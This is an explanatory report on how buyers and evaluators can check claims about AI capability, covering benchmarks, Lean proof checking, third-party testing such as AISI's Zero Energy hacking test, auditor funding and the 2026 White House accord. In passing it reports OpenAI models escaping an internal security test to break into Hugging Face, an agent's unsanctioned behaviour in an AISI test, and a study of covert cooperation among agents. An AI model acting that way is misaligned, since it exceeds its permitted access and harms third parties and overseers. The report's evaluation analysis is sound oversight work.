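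Even when a developer's score is accurate, its choice of benchmarks can make a model look more capable than it does in broader testing. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found this when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, in April 2026. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. On all the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's broader set, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

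| Benchmark, as run by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (programming, unpublished tasks) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (computer security) | 32% | 46% |

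CAISI combined its results into a single scale, on which Opus 4.6 had about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus would have about a 75% chance.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. This matters because CAISI is an American agency comparing a Chinese model with American ones. However, the gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on public test questions. The last three benchmarks in the table also require different skills, and DeepSeek may be weaker in those skills. A school that wants help with mathematics problems might reasonably choose DeepSeek based on these results, particularly as CAISI found it cheaper than an American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks.

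Independent tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Epoch ran several downloadable models through different hosting companies and found that some hosts returned empty answers, cut answers short or refused requests because of heavy traffic. Epoch counted these errors as wrong answers, and newer models were affected most. The choice of connection can also change a score. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported that scores on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between its own connection and a standard one. A buyer whose test produces a low score should read some of the failed answers before accusing the vendor of exaggeration.

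CAISI also notes that its SWE-bench results tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, scaffold and limit on how much text a model can process. When an independent score is lower than the developer's, the two sides can often find out why by exchanging their settings and complete records of a few tasks.

### Estimates that were too low

Institutions can also lose by underestimating AI. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

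Todd's forecasts were higher than most, but some were still far too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year early.

Test contamination can't explain all of this. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The training data couldn't have contained the answers, because nobody knew them yet. Superforecasters had also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach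 $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Revenue doesn't measure accuracy, but it shows that customers were paying for the products sooner than forecasters expected.

Todd partly blames a common misreading of low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial, but if a score doubles at regular intervals, that rise takes as long as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose an exam board finds in 2024 that a chatbot can complete only 4% of its coursework tasks and decides not to review its rules until 2028. If the share doubles every six months, it passes 60% within two years. The doubling cannot continue all the way to 100%, but the board's rules would be out of date well before the review.

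Srivastava's proposal to give evidence an expiry date makes as much sense when a product fails a fair test as when it passes. A hospital that rejects an AI scribe for leaving out details should keep the test recordings and, provided the vendor never kept copies, test a new version on them a few months later.

None of this supports a particular vendor's claim, because AI in general may advance faster than forecasters expect while a company advertises a product that does not work. Higher benchmark scores have also yet to produce equally visible changes across the economy. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have had large effects on GDP or employment by now.

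### Claims a computer can check

Buyers don't have to trust a developer's score if they can check the work itself. Mathematics is the clearest example. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October 2026, posted 722 manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%.

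OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. A Cornell mathematician told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

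About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The writer sets out every step in a formal language, and Lean rejects any step that does not follow. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this reduces the need for mathematicians to check each other's work repeatedly by hand. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, and a sign error that breaks an argument is the sort of mistake Lean would have caught.

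A buyer still has to make sure that the computer checked the right claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless version in Lean might allow zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as properly written but would not accept any proof of it. A different mistake could turn a hard theorem into an easy one, whose proof Lean would accept.

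Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a lesser result. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

Checking can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the code was 13 million lines long. Xena reports that it could not be run on an ordinary machine and needed a borrowed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This still takes far less expert time than reading the proof would. By contrast, OpenAI published ordinary written proofs for a set of research problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that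 it was hard to establish whether they were correct without expert review.

*FrontierMath Erdos* avoids two weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks. It gives models unsolved problems, so they cannot have memorised the exact answers, and accepts only formal proofs in Lean, so the marking is not in dispute.

A developer can make unsupported claims about a correct proof. The proof checker Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but not that it is new or that the writer has credited the right people. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results on problems that had supposedly "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement.

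A set of correct proofs also does not show how often the model fails. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* called the August results "a selection", and Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems the model had tried without success. OpenAI did give the number of attempts in its October release, which makes that release much more useful for judging the model's reliability.

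Some products sold to institutions also produce work that can be checked. If a hospital buys software to write staff rotas, a simple program can confirm that every shift has a nurse and that nobody works more than the legal limit. The hospital can run this check without knowing how the software works or what it scored on a benchmark. But as with Lean, someone has to write down the right requirements, because a rota can satisfy every listed rule and still put three newly qualified nurses in charge of a ward.

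Most claims in hospitals and courts cannot be fully checked this way, because no program can determine whether a medical summary has left out something important. Vendors can still make checking easier by linking each sentence of a summary to the part of the record it came from. A nurse could then quickly spot an invented detail, though not a missing one.

### From a high score to a working product

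A general-purpose model can have the knowledge a task requires and still fail to help its users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) measured both knowledge and benefit to users in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

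| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full description | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | Less than 35% | Less than 45% |

The people using the models did no better than the control group on either question. Some left out important symptoms when they described the problem. Others received a correct suggestion but did not include it in their final answer.

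The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. But a higher score on medical questions would not show that they are, since the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. The participants were members of the public acting out a written scenario. Doctors would probably describe symptoms more fully and recognise a good suggestion more often, so the gap might be smaller in a clinic.

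Improving the model may not help the product much. Suppose the model gives the right answer 95% of the time when it has all the details, users supply those details 60% of the time, and they follow a correct answer 70% of the time. If every other case fails, the product succeeds in about 40% of cases (0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70). A model that is right 99% of the time raises this only to about 42%. Keeping the original model but redesigning the product so that users supply the details 90% of the time raises it to about 60%.

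As with legal research tools, the result also depends on the vendor's database and settings, which the developer's score does not cover. A court considering such a product should therefore have its own staff try it on past cases, with the same documents, settings and time limits as in their ordinary work.

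## Can independent evaluators keep up?

A court can try an AI product on its own past cases, but it can't see which test results the underlying model's developer chose not to publish. It needs third-party evaluators for that, organisations that test or audit a system but neither make nor buy it. Only a few can properly examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and developers now release new ones every few weeks.

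### Who evaluates AI from outside

The UK government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, after announcing £100 million in start-up money for the team that became the institute. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. Its American counterpart is CAISI, the NIST centre that reran DeepSeek's benchmarks and helps federal buyers.

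The best-known non-profit evaluator is METR, an American group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own. It also investigates accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), links to a separate report by METR.

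Commercial testers include Vals AI, which ran the legal research tests, and security firms such as SpecterOps, which helped AISI build its hardest hacking test. Accounting firms may join them. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, November 2026) advises company directors on overseeing AI under a new agreement between developers and the US government. It was written for EY, a large accounting firm that could sell AI audits itself.

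### A developer's rating that held up

OpenAI rates its models by how much harm they could do, and "Critical" is its top rating for hacking ability. A model gets this rating if it can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself across many well-defended systems, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*. OpenAI announced around the start of September 2026 that its Astra model had reached that level. The rating is a warning, but it is also a capability claim that a company could gain from exaggerating, because customers may want the most powerful model.

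AISI tested the claim on Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a fictional research company. In earlier tests of this kind, AISI had deliberately left a weak route for the model to find, but this time it left none and followed many standard defensive practices. AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December. The times and costs below come from The Next Web's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

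| Model | Completed runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 22% by the formula behind the rule of three. But that limit applies only to this network, and OpenAI's definition refers to many systems. The test mainly supports one of OpenAI's criteria, that a model given only a broad goal can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target.

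AISI also disclosed its own setup error, which gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than AISI intended, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that they can move through a network than that they can get into one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

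The network also had no security staff watching for intruders, no cloud systems and no real users. AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a single test may not bring out everything a model can do. AISI reported the error and these limits alongside the result, so readers can judge how far to discount it. Buyers of Evolv's weapons scanners could not do the same, because the public report on the NCS4 test left out the knives the scanners missed.

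### Speed

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its own safety report on 17 November, and AISI's results appeared two weeks later. This was very fast for outside testing. Vals AI took three months to publish its October 2025 legal research results, and New York's audit of ShotSpotter appeared a year after the period it covered.

However, AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards against hacking switched off, not the product OpenAI sells. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards. A hospital's security officer can learn from the report what someone who had removed the safeguards could do with such a model, but not what an ordinary subscriber could do.

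Google's releases show how difficult it would be to test every new model. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). At that rate of one every 12 days, a developer would release about seven models in the time Vals AI took to publish its legal results, and about 30 in a year. AISI tested 30 systems from all developers in two years, or around 15 a year.

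The comparison is a little unfair to evaluators, since a new release may be a smaller or cheaper version of a model they have already tested. But a smaller version can make different mistakes, so a buyer who finds a report on "Gemini 4" still needs to know which version it covers.

Building a good test takes far longer than running it. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. At the median cost, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra used only about $2,000 of model usage. Meanwhile, the models kept improving. AISI measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months.

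Suppose a team spends five months building a test that should take an expert ten hours, twice as long as the hardest tasks the best model can manage when the work starts. If the length of task the best model can manage doubles every eight months, it will reach nearly eight hours by the time the test is finished. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it will pass ten hours, and the test will be out of date before anyone uses it. Something like this happened to Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

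Evaluators can recover some of this time by reusing tests, as NIST does in face recognition. Two models have now succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy, so evaluators can no longer use it to rank the strongest models by success rate, but they can still compare them on time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took less than half as long as its predecessor and cost less than half as much. Evaluators can also stop a test early once the answer is clear. AISI has released free software that does this, using more runs where the result is uncertain and fewer where it is already precise.

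In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit finding can become misleading "within days or weeks" because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. They suggest reviewing what changes slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals, and running automatic checks continuously on whatever changes fastest. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Each finding would also list the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions were no longer met.

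This is close to Srivastava's proposal to give evidence an expiry date, and it has the same weakness: somebody has to notice that the model has changed. A developer can alter a model without changing its name. Automatic checks would detect a large shift in its answers to a fixed set of questions, but could miss a change that affects only, say, medical notes in Portuguese.

### Access

Anyone with a subscription can test a model through its public interface, but testers can learn little from a refusal about what the model can do. Suppose a tester gives a public chatbot 100 hacking tasks, and it refuses 90, completes 6 and fails 4. With its safeguards off, the model might complete only those 6, or as many as 96. AISI could resolve this uncertainty for the Astra models because it tested them with the safeguards off.

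An outside tester also can't see whether the test questions were in the training data, how many versions the developer tried before publishing its best score, or what the developer's staff do with unreleased models. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. Developers that give testers more access usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. These developers can also strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

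With deeper access, an auditor could interview staff and examine the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. Training records might show whether a benchmark score reflects memorised answers. OpenAI could only infer memorisation when it questioned its competitors' models about SWE-bench. Test logs would show whether the published result was typical or the best of 27 attempts.

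The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by leading AI developers, acknowledges in its report on third-party assessments that outsiders have trouble repeating a developer's test. They may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact instructions and the marking scheme, which are often hard to get. Repeating a test is still worthwhile because it exposes errors in the developer's testing, such as biased scoring or a result that depends on one particular wording. Like differences in benchmark setup, these errors can make an honestly reported score misleading.

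Developers have reason to limit access, because a model with its safeguards off is dangerous to handle. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was running its models with reduced safeguards when they broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. In 2026 AISI published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of AISI's own hacking tests, and on 1 October it described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. An evaluator therefore needs a secure laboratory as well as good tests, and the expense keeps small organisations out.

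For most institutional purchases, testing through the ordinary interface is better than testing with deeper access to the model, because it covers the version staff will use, with every filter in place. Deeper access is more useful for checking the developer's broader claims, such as how it tested the model and whether the safeguards work.

### Money

Developers have plenty of money to pay for evaluation and want results before a launch. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, object to this source of funding because many assessors are small, so losing one large client could ruin them. Some assessors may also hold shares in a former employer or hope for a job at the company they are assessing. Koivula and Tlaie compare the situation to the collapse of Enron, the American energy company. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from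 Enron in consulting fees, and they argue that it ignored signs of fraud to keep the client.

By this account, the fees that compromised Andersen were for consulting, not for the audit, so the example does not by itself show that companies should never pay their auditors. Listed companies still pay their own auditors, but rules restrict the consulting those auditors can do for them, and a regulator can punish bad audits. The same approach might work for AI. NCS4's test of Evolv's scanners also suggests that control over the report can matter more than the fee.

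To make assessors independent of the companies they assess, Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would have to move to another company after a set period. Each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A developer spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year would therefore pay $9.5 million to $50 million, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit.

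An assessor paid this way could criticise one developer without losing its income. It might still hesitate to criticise a practice that all the developers share, because together they would supply most of the money. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. A contributor that disliked the findings could then stop paying unless the law required it to continue.

Taxpayers fund AISI, so OpenAI can't influence it through fees, but AISI still needs OpenAI's cooperation to test models before release. OpenAI has called on governments to strengthen the public institutions that do this testing. But a new government can cut an institute's budget or change its priorities. Governments also have their own interests, for example when CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones.

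Buyers have the strongest interest in an accurate answer, but each would prefer somebody else to pay. Suppose a thorough test of a hospital product costs $500,000. If 200 hospitals share the bill, each pays $2,500. If 150 of them wait to read the results for free, the other 50 have to pay $10,000 each, and some of those may drop out too. A central purchaser such as Supply Ontario can avoid this by paying once for everyone. Charities have paid for much of the work on general-purpose models so far, but Koivula and Tlaie consider charitable funding too small and unpredictable to build a profession on.

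### Skills and accreditation

An evaluator has to understand both AI and the field in which people will use it. The Frontier Model Forum gives the examples of a security specialist for hacking risks and a biologist for biological ones. AISI, one of the best-equipped evaluators, still brought in SpecterOps to help build Zero Energy and asked Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to review the design. Expertise in one field is little help in another, so a team that can judge an attack on a computer network has no special ability to notice that a doctor's note leaves out the patient's low mood.

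Evaluators also have no common technical standards for testing frontier models, which makes their results hard to compare. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into Zero Energy with more time or different instructions. Another evaluator with a longer time limit could have reported a success, and both reports would have been correct.

*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but decided not to release it. Secrecy may stop developers from tuning their models to the tests. But if officials say a model has passed, a buyer can't find out what it passed.

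Financial auditors need a licence and answer to a supervisor that can take it away. Frontier AI evaluators had no equivalent in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues proposed a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for specialities. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees auditors of listed companies. Without such a system, buyers have to judge an evaluator by its published work, its contract with the developer and its willingness to report its own mistakes.

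Introducing accreditation too early could also do harm. Rules written for the tests of 2026 might require auditors to keep running those tests in 2028, when every model can pass them. The cost of qualifying could limit the market to a few large firms. Brundage and colleagues recognise the first danger and warn against audits becoming a checkbox exercise.

### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accreditation as one part of a larger plan. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practices in the industry. They would examine the whole company instead of one model at a time, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside has used it. This happened in the Hugging Face break-in, six months after the paper was published.

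Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", so that a reader can tell how much an audit proves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
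| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The same, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Since levels 3 and 4 aren't possible yet, no audit today can rule out serious deception. A level 1 audit might well catch an honest company's mistake, such as testing its model on the wrong cases, because the company would hand over its test data and the auditor would see the problem. It might not catch a company that arranged for staff to make investors' test purchases go through, as Nate allegedly did.

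The plan also protects against the kind of influence Evolv had over NCS4. Auditors would choose their own measures, and developers could correct factual errors but not shape the conclusions. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors and developers would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and industry would have to wait before starting the new job.

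More than 40 people contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, though they do not all endorse every part of it. Several work for organisations that test AI or could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a long-established product tester. They know the subject well, but they would also gain from a rule requiring developers to hire auditors.

The Frontier Model Forum gives outsiders a smaller role. In its view, third parties can confirm a developer's tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, but their work complements internal safety work and doesn't replace it. The forum would let developers decide when to call in an assessor and how deep the assessment should go. It argues that internal teams know their systems best, which is true, but those teams also work for the company whose claims are in question. A reader should check which of the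 three jobs an assessor did, because a developer may truthfully say that it "worked with" an outside expert who only helped write the test questions.

### What developers have promised

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed a voluntary agreement with the White House that included independent audits. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the agreement had no dates until 3 December, when the companies accepted the following deadlines.

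| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check that it is keeping the agreement | 31 January 2027 |

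The companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, which is little time to find and vet one when few are qualified. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five commitments requires publishing the auditors' findings, and each company will write its own minimum standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways".

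Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it. Existing law may supply some pressure. The FTC could act against a company that falsely advertised having had an audit, even if the company's original promise was voluntary. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as a start.

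### What the law requires

Duball reports that US states are concentrating on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions about people, while Congress remains deadlocked. But California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It also bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks from their models. It does not require an outside audit. New York has passed a similar law.

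The European Union goes further. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which calls for independent evaluation of the most powerful models in some circumstances. The code makes an exception for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, so a shortage of evaluators can excuse them from this requirement.

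The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that schools, police forces and courts use. Their makers will have to state each system's accuracy in its instructions, but for most uses they can assess their own compliance. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone most of them until December 2027.

### Safety audits and product accuracy

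A developer could keep all these promises without anyone checking whether a product built on its model gives correct answers. The auditors under the White House agreement will monitor "model safety". The Frontier Model Forum says its report does not cover general evaluations of performance. Zero Energy measured how well a model breaks into networks, which does not show how well it summarises a witness statement.

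*Frontier AI Auditing* comes closer to buyers' concerns, because it counts false medical information and other harm from unreliable performance among the risks an auditor should examine. But the auditor would examine the model's developer, and an AI scribe's mistakes also depend on the vendor's microphone software, instructions and note templates. That vendor may be a small company that no frontier auditor will examine. The proposed health assurance laboratories would be better placed to test such products.

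A vendor may soon be able to truthfully advertise that its product runs on an "independently audited" model. A hospital could easily take this to mean that somebody had tested the product's medical accuracy. Before relying on the claim, the hospital should ask what the audit covered, which exact version of the model was audited, and who has tested the finished product and on what cases.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to require frontier audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence, which would give developers a commercial reason to accept auditors. But an agency with a fixed budget for checking a product should first test it on the agency's own work. An ordinary agency is much more likely to suffer from wrong answers than from the dangers frontier auditors look for, and it can measure the wrong answers itself. The audit is worth more where the agency gives the model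 access to its computer systems, because a failure like the one at Hugging Face could then happen inside them.
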